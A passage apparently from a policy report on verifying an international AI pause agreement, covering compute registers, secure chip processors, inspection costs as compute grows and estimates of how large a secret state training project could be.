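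Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. One approach is for each data centre to keep a register of its computing jobs and let inspectors rerun a sample. If the register accounts for nearly all the available computing time, too little remains for a large secret training run. The reruns have to take place in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak their secrets, and such a data centre would be difficult to build. Another approach is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

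Whistleblowers and interviews with staff can reveal violations that no device would detect. Governments might also want to test each other's models without seeing the weights. Some chips can already run approved code in a protected area that hides sensitive data, but a determined state may be able to break that protection.

Most of these technical methods need years of development. Physical access can often substitute for them, but it requires more intrusive inspections. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable ways to verify agreements, and argues that early research could reduce both the costs and the security concerns. Cheaper monitoring is one of the most effective ways to make a pause last in the agreement game, so work on verification is useful before any agreement exists.

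Growing compute could make inspections more expensive as well as more urgent. To rule out a secret project with 100,000 chips, inspectors must account for 99 percent of the world's chips if there are 10 million, and 99.9 percent if there are 100 million. The cost of monitoring is fixed in the game, but if it rose with compute, cooperation would fail sooner.

One of Plan A's co-authors gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese secret project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. Another puts the overall risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other countries to act, at about 20 percent. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remain very uncertain.

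A project of this size would be much weaker than the cheater in Gan's game, which continues its entire research programme in secret. If hiding left a country with only a hundredth of its research compute, its own research would be a tenth as fast. In the simple example, it would then need about 28 months to catch up instead of 12. Inspections that miss a secret project can therefore still lengthen the response window, as long as they keep the project small.
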